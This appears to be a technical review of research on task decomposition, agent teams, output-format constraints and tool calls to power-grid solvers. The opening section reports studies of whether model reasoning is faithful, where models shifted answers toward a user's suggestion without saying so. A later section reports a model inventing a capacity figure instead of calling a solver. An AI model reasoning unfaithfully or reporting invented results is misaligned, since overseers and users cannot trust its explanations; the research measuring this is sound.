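Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared ordinary chain-of-thought with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions, using a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single call. In factored decomposition, each subquestion went to a separate call that did not include the original question, and a final call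 combined the answers. For example, if the question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call would give the year The Shins formed and another the year Paramore formed.

Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so the researchers tested faithfulness indirectly. They cut the reasoning short at various points to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. They inserted a mistake into one step, had the model regenerate the later steps, and checked whether the answer changed. They also added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion, it cannot fully explain the model's answers.

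| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

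Answering subquestions in separate calls (factored decomposition) gave the most faithful reasoning on all three tests but the lowest accuracy of the reasoning methods. It kept about a third of chain-of-thought's improvement over prompts with worked examples but no reasoning, which scored 79.7%. Writing subquestions within a single call had mixed effects on faithfulness. It made answers depend more on the steps, but it also made the model more easily swayed by the user's suggestion. With separate calls, the model was probably harder to sway because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include the user's suggestion. The separation also explains some of the lost accuracy, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

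Another attempt to bias the model, by making "A" the correct answer in every worked example, had little effect on any of the three methods. The test with inserted mistakes also implies a drawback for operational work, since a real mistake in a step is more likely to affect the final answer when that answer depends more on the steps.

The study covered 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a single model from 2023. Models that reason at length before answering may show a different trade-off.

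### What a handoff loses and what it saves

Information theory gives a general reason to expect losses. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single call can read, and M the messages that a split system writes from C and passes on. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about Y, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to model calls. Under this inequality, messages written from a context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself. A call with the full context could write the same messages and answer from them, so its best possible answer is at least as good. The argument assumes that the model uses its context perfectly, which language models do not.

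Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a split version on questions that require several facts, giving both the same total budget of reasoning tokens. In the split version, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, separate calls worked through them, and a last call wrote the answer. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and the split version 37.6% across four models and two sets of questions. With 100 tokens, the split version led by 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela found this too little for useful reasoning with either approach. At larger budgets, they found that the single call was the best option or statistically tied with the best. On one set at 500 tokens, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% with the split version and 60.0% with a single call. The Gemini models also produced more visible reasoning when the task was split, so their budgets may not have been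 equal.

The questions in that experiment were short. With long inputs, a model's imperfect use of its context may reduce reliability more than a handoff does. Anchan and Sen compare the two effects by measuring each loss as −ln(probability of success), so that the losses of successive steps add up. A small loss is close to the probability of failure. In their calculation, each step adds *a* tokens to the context, and the loss per step rises by *r* for each token in the context. A handoff note is *n* tokens long and causes a loss of *h* by leaving things out.

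Over a task of L steps, a single conversation carries about aL/2 more tokens per step, on average, than a series of fresh calls would without their notes. This costs it r × aL/2 per step. Each fresh call loses h + rn because of its note. A new call for every step is therefore better when:

L > 2(h + rn) / (ra)

If each transaction in a ledger adds 400 tokens, each note has 300 tokens, r is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, then the right-hand side is 21.5, so splitting is better from 22 transactions onwards. A call can also cover several steps. For long tasks, the best number of steps per call is about √(2h/(ra)), which is between four and five here. If accuracy does not depend on context length, r is zero and splitting never helps.

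They then tried this with real calls to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model had to keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds and reversals, some of which referred to earlier transactions only by number. One version used a single growing conversation, while the other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a handoff note from the previous one. Both versions processed the same 100 ledgers of each length.

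| Transactions | Final balance right, one conversation | Final balance right, fresh every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. The fresh conversations avoided most of that rise, but about 3% of their steps still failed, and these errors accumulated until nine in ten of the longest ledgers ended with a wrong balance. At 100 transactions, the split version processed about 0.2 million input tokens per ledger. The single conversation processed 2 million because the model had to reread it at every step. Anchan and Sen predicted from separate measurements that splitting would start to outperform the single conversation at ten transactions, but they ran no ledgers that short.

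The content of the notes also mattered. In a separate test, steps failed 5.2% of the time when a conversation continued, 3.2% when it restarted from a note of about 137 tokens, and 1.8% when the note was about 255 tokens. The instructions were to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal in the ledgers reached back more than twelve transactions. As in the Towers of Hanoi, the designers knew what later steps would need, but in a real complaint or claim, a detail that looks irrelevant at one step may decide the case later.

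A long context does not always make a model's answers much less accurate. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong results rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of responses without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. They suggest repeating the format instruction next to the question, which would be simpler than splitting the task.

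### Who chooses the split

In many systems a model divides the work among several agents as it goes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team across six benchmarks and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total number of iterations. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse.

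The best result came from financial analysis, where a team under a coordinating agent raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, with little need to wait for each other. The worst result came from a planning benchmark in the game Minecraft, where single agents scored 56.8%, coordinated teams 28.2% and agents working without communication 17.0%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

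Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. On a benchmark of office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, yet teams whose members communicated directly did slightly better, at 66.4%. The researchers' statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance on held-out configurations, though it picked the best arrangement 87% of the time. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of single agents. The researchers also report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold in coordinated teams, but those figures estimate extra work from the agents' logs.

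A comparison of automatic and expert-designed splits suggests that how well a task is divided matters a great deal. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six frameworks that design their own teams of agents with a majority vote over five chains of thought from a single model. The vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost, although some frameworks helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with very hard mathematics. Many of the generated teams did little more than attempt the whole question several times.

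The researchers then built a test that should favour splitting. Each problem contains long tables of share prices and the trades of several investors, and the model must work out which investor could have reached a target profit or loss first (or last). In their own design, one call turns the problem into a structured description. A program then makes two calls for each investor, one to extract the relevant prices and then one to do the calculations. Ordinary code compares the results.

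According to figures Anchan and Sen quote from the study, this design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% with majority voting to 96.5%, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. The automatic frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same test, at two to five times the cost of voting. Some of the expert design's advantage must come from the code that coordinates the calls and makes the final comparison, and its designers also wrote the test. The design helped weaker models much less. The open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%, probably because it still made too many mistakes within individual steps.

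## Required output formats

When a task passes through several calls, a program has to read the output of one before it can start the next. Free text makes this hard, because one reply may open with the order number and another may mention it at the end. Designers therefore often require a format such as JSON, with the order number in one labelled field and the refund in another. Requiring a format can also change the answer, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much it reduces accuracy and why.

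### Four ways to impose a format

The designer usually writes a schema, a description of the fields that must appear and the type of value each can hold. There are four common ways to get a model to follow it:

- An instruction in the prompt describes the format. This is advisory, so the model may still drop a bracket or add a sentence before the JSON.
- JSON mode, a setting that several model providers offer, guarantees valid JSON but not any particular fields.
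- Constrained decoding against a schema also guarantees the fields and the types of their values.
- A forced function call makes the model reply with the arguments of a named function. If the function only receives the answer and does no work of its own, it is simply another format.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A constrained decoder works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, then the new probability is:

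P′(t) = P(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Suppose the refund desk's form has reached a field called "eligible", which can only hold true or false, and three tokens share all the probability:

| Next token | Model's probability | After constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.5 | 0 |
| true | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| false | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Z is 0.5 here, so the probability of each allowed token doubles, and "true" remains 1.5 times as likely as "false". But if "Probably" would always have continued as "Probably not", the unconstrained model would have answered no 70% of the time, whereas the constrained model answers yes 60% of the time.

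### Answers before reasons

If a form puts the "eligible" field before the "reasons" field, the model has to give its answer before it has written any reasoning, as it does when a prompt asks for the conclusion first.

A required output format can accidentally stop a model from reasoning before it answers. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, every reply put the answer before the reason, so the model was in effect answering without chain-of-thought.

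A schema with no field for reasoning can also lower accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked four models to solve 100 hard competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o got 56.3% right with chain-of-thought, 17.0% when the prompt asked for JSON containing only the answer, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a reasoning field before the answer. The other three models lost at most about five percentage points with answer-only JSON, but nothing enforced that format, so they may have written out some working anyway.

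*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that uses a schema in which each part begins with a free-text reasoning field. The system scored about the same as chain-of-thought or slightly better, and only 0.8% of its replies needed a second attempt to repair the format. Field names can also act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of field names substantially altered accuracy on school mathematics, though the direction varied between models.

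### The 2024 study and its critics

Tam and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how much required formats hurt performance. They tested five models on reasoning tasks, with nine variations of each prompt, and found that stricter formats generally led to lower scores. On grade-school word problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in plain text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely changed.

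Some of the larger drops probably had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the same problems when the prompt specified JSON fields, but a program could not read about 60% of its JSON replies on that test. Broken JSON does not explain every drop, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the letter task even though only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable.

According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), Kurt attributed the losses in a reply to prompt design and to the way the researchers extracted answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later found mistakes in the prompts. One prompt told the model to pick one of "four choices" and then listed seven letters. Some worked examples for a task about swapping objects came from an unrelated dataset. One of these paired the sentence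 "The Norwegian man was boring" with the answer "race".

Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a full schema. The model scored about three points lower than with plain text on word problems, one point lower on object swaps and three points higher on the letter task. The effect on accuracy was evidently not the same for every model or method of enforcement.

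### Ten models with a simple schema

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, and compared both with free-form answers. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and every schema had just two fields, one for reasoning followed by one for the answer.

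Six of the ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. On average, these six answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free form, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a decoder also enforced it. Most of the drop therefore came with the request for a format. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

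Constrained decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can lead a model into a valid opening whose valid endings are all unlikely. Researchers have devised sampling methods that correct for this, but this finding implies that they can recover only the part of the loss caused by enforcing the format.

Of the four proprietary models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored one to three points higher on average when the prompt requested a format than in free form, while the older GPT-5-nano scored about five points lower. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models' results came from special training, training in general or size.

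Enforcement could still sharply lower a model's score. GPT-5.4-nano's score in mathematics fell by 59 points when a decoder enforced XML, but did not fall when JSON was enforced. Under XML, the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had focused on JSON.

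Merely asking for a format may lower accuracy by changing how much visible reasoning a model writes. In the open-weight models, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply the most. However, Lee and colleagues did not vary the length directly.

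The measured loss also depended on how the researchers marked the answers. In mathematics, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program marked the answers and 6.6 points when a model did, because the program missed many correct answers written in unfamiliar notation.

### Truncation and spare capacity

In June 2026, Fan's study tested a much heavier form. Its JSON schema ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit, name potential pitfalls, check each step and describe another way to verify the answer. A control prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose, so that a comparison between the two would isolate the effect of the format. These are the average scores on the 100 hard mathematics problems:

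| Model | Chain-of-thought | Same content in prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On grade-school problems, the same JSON schema changed each model's score by no more than four points. Fan's explanation is that a model keeps track of brackets, quotation marks and field order through the same token generation it uses to reason, and has enough capacity for both unless the problem is near the limit of its ability.

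For Haiku, though, the large gap between prose and JSON came mostly from the limit on reply length. Fan had limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON replies. Of those 49 replies, 45 were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought Haiku's JSON accuracy up to 84.0%, less than five points below chain-of-thought and higher than the 80.7% for prose, which Fan appears to have measured only at the lower limit.

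GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence of competition for capacity. None of its replies hit the limit, and raising the limit only took it from 34% to 36%. Fan also compared several ways of getting answers from it on the same problems:

| Required output | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no set fields | 51% | 436 |
| Heavy JSON schema, by instruction | 34% | 852 |
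| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The nine-point drop in JSON mode could be due to chance, but the other two drops are too large for that. When forced to call a function, the model wrote the arguments without reasoning first. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in only 8 of 100 replies and scored 57%. GPT-4o also scored 57%, and in 70 of its 100 replies it wrote out its reasoning and then called the function. The lower scores therefore seem to come from the lack of room to reason rather than from function calls themselves.

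Fan's broader claim, that a format does more harm when a model has less spare capacity, has some statistical support. Across four models and four harder tests, JSON tended to do more harm to models that had scored lower on the other tests. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of capacity. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate with chain-of-thought, and Fan infers that Sonnet had more spare capacity because it used far fewer tokens on problems that both solved (a median of 94, against 665 for Haiku). GPT-4o-mini also lost 24 points with JSON on a test of tracking swapped objects, even though it had scored 90% without JSON and so should have had capacity to spare.

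Sonnet's resistance is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later reran the heavy schema, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores in other conditions held steady. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's service but could not confirm it. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME mathematics competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance.

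### Constraints on format, validity and reasoning

A reply to this line of work appeared in October 2026. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most of the apparent harm comes from comparing unequal prompts and output formats, and that constrained decoding itself usually helps. They distinguish three types of constraint:

- A format constraint fixes the layout, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field, but lets the field hold any text.
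- A validity constraint also rules out answers that cannot be right, such as a negative number of apples.
- A reasoning constraint dictates part of the reasoning, for example by forcing it to open with "Let's think step by step".

Their theoretical argument follows from the formula for constrained decoding. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let Y be the correct answer, written as T tokens. At each token of Y, the decoder divides the model's probability by that step's Z. Therefore:

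P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can exceed 1, so P′(Y) is at least as large as P(Y), provided the schema allows the correct answer. If the decoder blocks any token the model might otherwise have written along the way, the correct answer becomes more likely. The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, because these may exclude good reasoning as well as bad.

The experiments used ten open models, again on mathematics and letter tasks. In one task, the models reasoned freely about the last letters of four names and then gave the answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON layout added about a point or less for nine of the ten models, while requiring exactly four letters added between 1 and 17 points. One model correctly worked out the letters a, a, d and y but wrote "aaday", which the four-letter constraint corrected to "aady". Reasoning constraints had mixed results. The forced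 opening generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that reasoning inside JSON can be worse. With constraints applied in both cases, their models scored up to 12 points lower on grade-school mathematics when they reasoned in a JSON field than when they reasoned in free text and then filled in the JSON. They attribute the gap to the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did.

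### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no points in the April study and 36 in the June study, but the April schema had two fields and a limit of 8,192 tokens. When Fan used a schema of similar size, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its chain-of-thought score in the same experiment.

Scoring rules account for another part of the difference in results. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if the format was wrong, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted it only if a program could read it in exactly the required form. If the customer in the refund example is not eligible, "false" is the correct answer, and constrained decoding raises its probability from 20% to 40%, as the proof requires. But a person reading the unconstrained replies would also accept "Probably not", and so would mark 70%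 of them correct.

The strict rule can make enforcing a format look extremely useful. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on grade-school mathematics when the prompt only asked for JSON and 86.7% when its output was constrained to JSON. Almost none of its unconstrained replies met the rule, which rejected even valid JSON if the model had wrapped it in code-block marks. An operator whose software would reject such replies needs to fix this, but a line of code to remove the marks might be enough.

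Studies also disagree about how much the decoder lowers scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing the format in the decoder lowered scores by 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 1.2 on Qwen3-8B, while asking for JSON changed them by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, at least, enforcement accounted for most of the loss.

A calendar test in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the theory. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into function calls. Every call was valid whether the prompt asked for JSON or a decoder enforced the same schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the decoder. In 102 of the decoder's 104 failures, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a booking for 180.

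Constrained decoding should have changed little here, because the unconstrained calls already satisfied the schema. The decoder may have allowed fewer layouts than the schema, for instance in spacing or field order, or the software may have had a bug. Ray did not isolate the cause, but another model's accuracy in the same study differed between two constrained decoding programs. The theory assumes an ideal decoder and an unchanged prompt, so a particular installation may behave differently.

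Together, the studies suggest that a short schema that puts reasoning first lowers the scores of recent commercial models little or not at all. Smaller and open-weight models often score several points lower, and long schemas or forced calls can reduce scores far more. An operator can easily check the effect by running the same cases with and without the format, on the model and software it plans to use.

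### Reasoning first, formatting later

The most consistent remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to follow the format. One way is to use two calls, one to answer freely and another to convert the answer to the required format. Lee and colleagues compared this with single-call formatting across 72 combinations of open-weight model, test and format. Two calls did significantly better in 42 and worse in 2, and gained 6.8 points on average. Switching on built-in reasoning gained 9.2 points on average but made results worse in 11 combinations.

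Fan got a similar recovery within one reply by asking the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then put the solution into JSON. Haiku rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for chain-of-thought, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. The two models regained 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, respectively. However, the JSON in this version also had far fewer fields than the heavy schema, and Fan's other results show that a shorter schema helps on its own. Haiku scored 86.0% with a medium-sized schema and no separate reasoning phase, so the new order may account for only part of its gain. GPT-4o-mini reached only 47.1% with the medium schema, so more of its gain could come from the order.

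A decoder can also make the switch itself. In the January study by Nguyen and colleagues, the model reasons without constraints until it produces a trigger token, and the decoder then enforces the schema for the answer. This adds only about 5 to 20 tokens, whereas a second call roughly doubles the total. When an opening curly bracket could trigger the switch, the decoder sometimes started enforcing the schema while the model was still reasoning, and accuracy on word problems fell by more than 30%. Using the end-of-reply token as the trigger avoided this.

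The final step sometimes corrected answers too. One model worked out that a dancer's partner was Helga, but the question asked for a letter. The constraint led it to give the matching letter, A. But a conversion step can introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) notes that a model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning leaves an empty answer.

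Training may eventually make the separation less important. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a way to train models to write under a grammar, the set of rules that a constrained decoder enforces. The training raised their scores under constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

### Valid forms with wrong contents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and logic problems, which need long chains of reasoning. Much operational work consists of sorting cases into categories or copying details into forms, so a required format may do less harm there. On classification tasks, including medical diagnosis and financial texts, Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode often matched or beat free text. They suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes. In Fan's tests, heavy JSON raised Haiku's score by 15 points on law questions, where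 the schema required an analysis of each option, but lowered it by 13 points on physics questions.

The choice of category names may matter more than the format. Nguyen and colleagues had four models label film reviews as positive or negative. Forcing them to use one of those two words changed almost nothing. When the decoder allowed only alternatives such as "favorable" and "disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt still asked for the original words, which may have made the drop larger. A company that forces a model to use internal category codes should probably explain them in the prompt.

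A validity constraint also needs an option for unexpected cases. If a refund form accepts only order numbers from the customer's account, the model cannot enter an invented one. But if the complaint is about an order placed through someone else's account, every permitted value is wrong.

The test closest to everyday form-filling uses restaurant orders. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four models on 300 orders with a small menu. The models had to produce an order, ask for clarification or reject the request on safety grounds. Li compared a prompt that included the schema with the same prompt plus enforcement of that schema. An order counted as correct only if every detail matched, and as unsafe if the model accepted something it should have stopped, such as a dish with an allergen.

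| Model | Valid form, prompt → enforced | Correct, prompt → enforced | Unsafe acceptance, prompt → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Enforcement made every form valid but left most of the errors. It did not clearly change the accuracy of the three larger models, but it reduced unsafe acceptances in the two smallest. Asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3-30B ordered two with avocado. It also accepted fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had said she could not have dairy. Li's schema lists the decision to accept before the reasons. Putting the reasons first might have worked better, but Li did not test this.

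A fixed format may also make behaviour more consistent without making it more accurate, so an operator could get the same wrong category every time. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* examined questions with many acceptable answers and found that merely asking for structured output narrowed the range of answers models chose.

Li recommends that a separate program check each order against the menu and the safety rules, and that the system ask the customer when a check fails instead of repairing the order itself. The program would catch the cheese sauce if the form had recorded the dairy restriction. It would miss the second avocado, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order even though this customer did not place it.

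## Function calls that hand steps to other programs

Besides using a program to check an order after the model writes it, a designer can have the model call a function that carries out a whole step for it. These functions do work the model would otherwise have to do, unlike the forced calls that lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which only held the model's own answer. Power grids make a good test case because engineers already have programs that solve the relevant equations.

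### Six points where a call can go wrong

Shamseldein (2026), in *Grid-Mind*, describes an assistant that assesses requests to connect equipment to a power grid. Suppose an engineer asks how much extra load bus 14 can take. (A bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect.)

1. **Description.** The model sees a list of eleven functions, with the arguments each one needs. The function find_max_capacity needs a network file, a bus number and a type of connection. A vague description can cause errors at any later point.
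2. **Choice.** The model should pick find_max_capacity. It might instead pick a function that only calculates the grid's present state, make a call when the question needs none, or skip the call and invent a figure.
3. **Arguments.** The model fills in bus 14 and "load". A program can reject a bus that does not exist, but it cannot tell that bus 41 is the wrong one.
4. **Execution.** The program tests a load in the middle of the range from 0 to 500 MW, discards half the range and repeats until it is within 1 MW of the limit. This takes eight or nine rounds.
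5. **Returned result.** The program returns the largest acceptable load and what limits it. The model may read the wrong field or misunderstand what a figure measures.
6. **Use.** The model writes its reply, in which it may ignore or misreport the result.

A well-tested program removes calculation errors at the fourth point and some bad arguments at the third. The other errors can still occur unless the designer adds more checks.

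In Shamseldein's tests, DeepSeek-R1 once answered this question without calling the function and gave a limit of about 127 MW, when the true limit was 3.9 MW. Shamseldein then added a program that recognises capacity questions and runs the search itself, so the search no longer depends on the model calling the function. It is unclear how many invented figures this prevents, because two DeepSeek models chose the right function on eight capacity questions even without this program.

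DeepSeek-V3 made the right choice, which was sometimes to call nothing, on 84% of 50 varied requests and took 15.9 seconds on average. Another added rule made the system ask for missing details before running an assessment, which raised its score on 15 incomplete requests from 13.3% to 100%. But it also asked for details when requests were already complete, and this caused most of its remaining errors.

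### Power flow by reasoning alone

A power-flow calculation finds the voltage at every bus and the power on every line. The power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. Optimal power flow also finds how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding any limits.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, March 2026) tested six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters and no tools, on optimal power-flow problems. Each model's solutions passed about 55–60% of the checks, most of which only tested whether a voltage or a generator's output was within limits given in the prompt. Before any extra training, the models almost always met those limits on the 14-bus and 30-bus grids, but they satisfied the power-balance equations at only 0.1% to 12% of buses.

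Training on solved examples improved the format of the answers, but the answers still didn't satisfy most of the equations. Rewarding models for meeting constraints had mixed effects. In one model's answers, the share of buses where the equations were satisfied rose from 10.6% to 24.6% on the 30-bus grid but fell from 3.9% to 1.4% on the 14-bus grid.

Prescribing the method does not reliably help either. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested models on a grid of only three buses, using a textbook method that repeatedly updates each voltage until the values settle. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 5% of the correct answer in 54% of cases when the prompt was a plain question, but in only 16% when the prompt listed five steps and asked for a table of the working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38% with every prompt. The detailed prompt may not really reduce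 Gemini's accuracy, because in a second run with 100 new cases Gemini did best (53%) with a prompt that required the working. No combination of model and prompt was accurate enough to replace a solver.

### The same problems with a solver

Two groups have compared models with and without a solver on the same cases. In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, multiple-choice questions about a small grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) covers power flow and the scheduling of electric-vehicle charging.

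| Task | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| 150 grid questions, seven models | 41.3–49.3% correct | 97.3–100% correct |
| Power flow, 14 buses, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2 MW average error per line | 0.003 MW |
| Power flow, 118 buses, Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.8 MW average error per line | 0.002 MW |
| Vehicle charging, GPT-4o | 209 kWh undelivered per day | 28 kWh |

The reference answers also came from solvers, so the near-perfect scores mean the models passed information to and from the solver correctly. They do not measure how well the solver represents a real grid.

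In the multiple-choice test, scores improved most on questions about losses and voltages, and little on questions that models could answer from the grid's description. With the solver, the models made eight errors in 1,050 answers. They skipped the call once and misinterpreted the solver's output seven times, for instance by calculating a line's losses from the figures at only one end. Questions typically took one to four calls, and average times were 17 to 27 seconds.

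In the charging test, the model with a solver produced the same schedules as the solver alone, but it took about 30 seconds per day of bookings, while the solver alone took less than a second. The model helped by interpreting requests in ordinary language and explaining the results. A charging site that already has its bookings in a database could call the solver directly.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* also proposes two measures for the last steps of a call:

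faithfulness = reported figures that match the program's output, within a set tolerance / all reported figures

safe-failure rate = P(the system withholds its figures and explains the failure | the result fails its checks)

Neither measure would detect a wrong function argument. If the engineer asks about bus 14 and the model accurately reports the limit for bus 41, it still scores 100% on faithfulness.

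Arguments become a bigger problem when a request needs several programs. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Request, Multiple Experts*, ran 40 grid requests three times each. When a single model chose the functions and filled in all the arguments, 65.0% of results were correct with Qwen-Plus and 66.7% with DeepSeek-V3. Wrong arguments were the most common error. Their own system uses one model call to plan the sub-tasks in plain language and a separate call for each program to turn its sub-task into a command. With either model, 95.8% of its results were correct, and it took only two to three seconds longer than plain function calling, which averaged 5 to 45 seconds depending on the type of request.

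Splitting up the work may not explain all of this gain. Without the worked examples in its prompts, the system scored 50.0% and 44.2%, worse than plain function calling. In another version, the models received the programs' source code and had to write a script themselves. They got 15.0% and 33.3% right and took far longer. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may write such scripts much better.

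### When to reason before choosing an action

A solver cannot decide whether a request needs one. In October 2026, Han, Kang and colleagues studied this kind of decision in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, using a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. Given a written policy, a list of functions and a customer's message, the model had to choose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing detail, ask for confirmation, call one function, call several, pass the case to a person, or refuse.

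The first test covered 2,800 cases under the kinds of policy the model had been trained on. In the fast version, the model chose an action by outputting a single token, without reasoning. In the slow version, it reasoned and then wrote JSON.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Decisions that changed after a restart | 0.29% | 3.00% |
| Median time | 0.085 seconds | 8.89 seconds |

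The learned decision was far faster and more consistent than the reasoned one. It was also about as accurate, except on unfamiliar policies, where reasoning was much more accurate.

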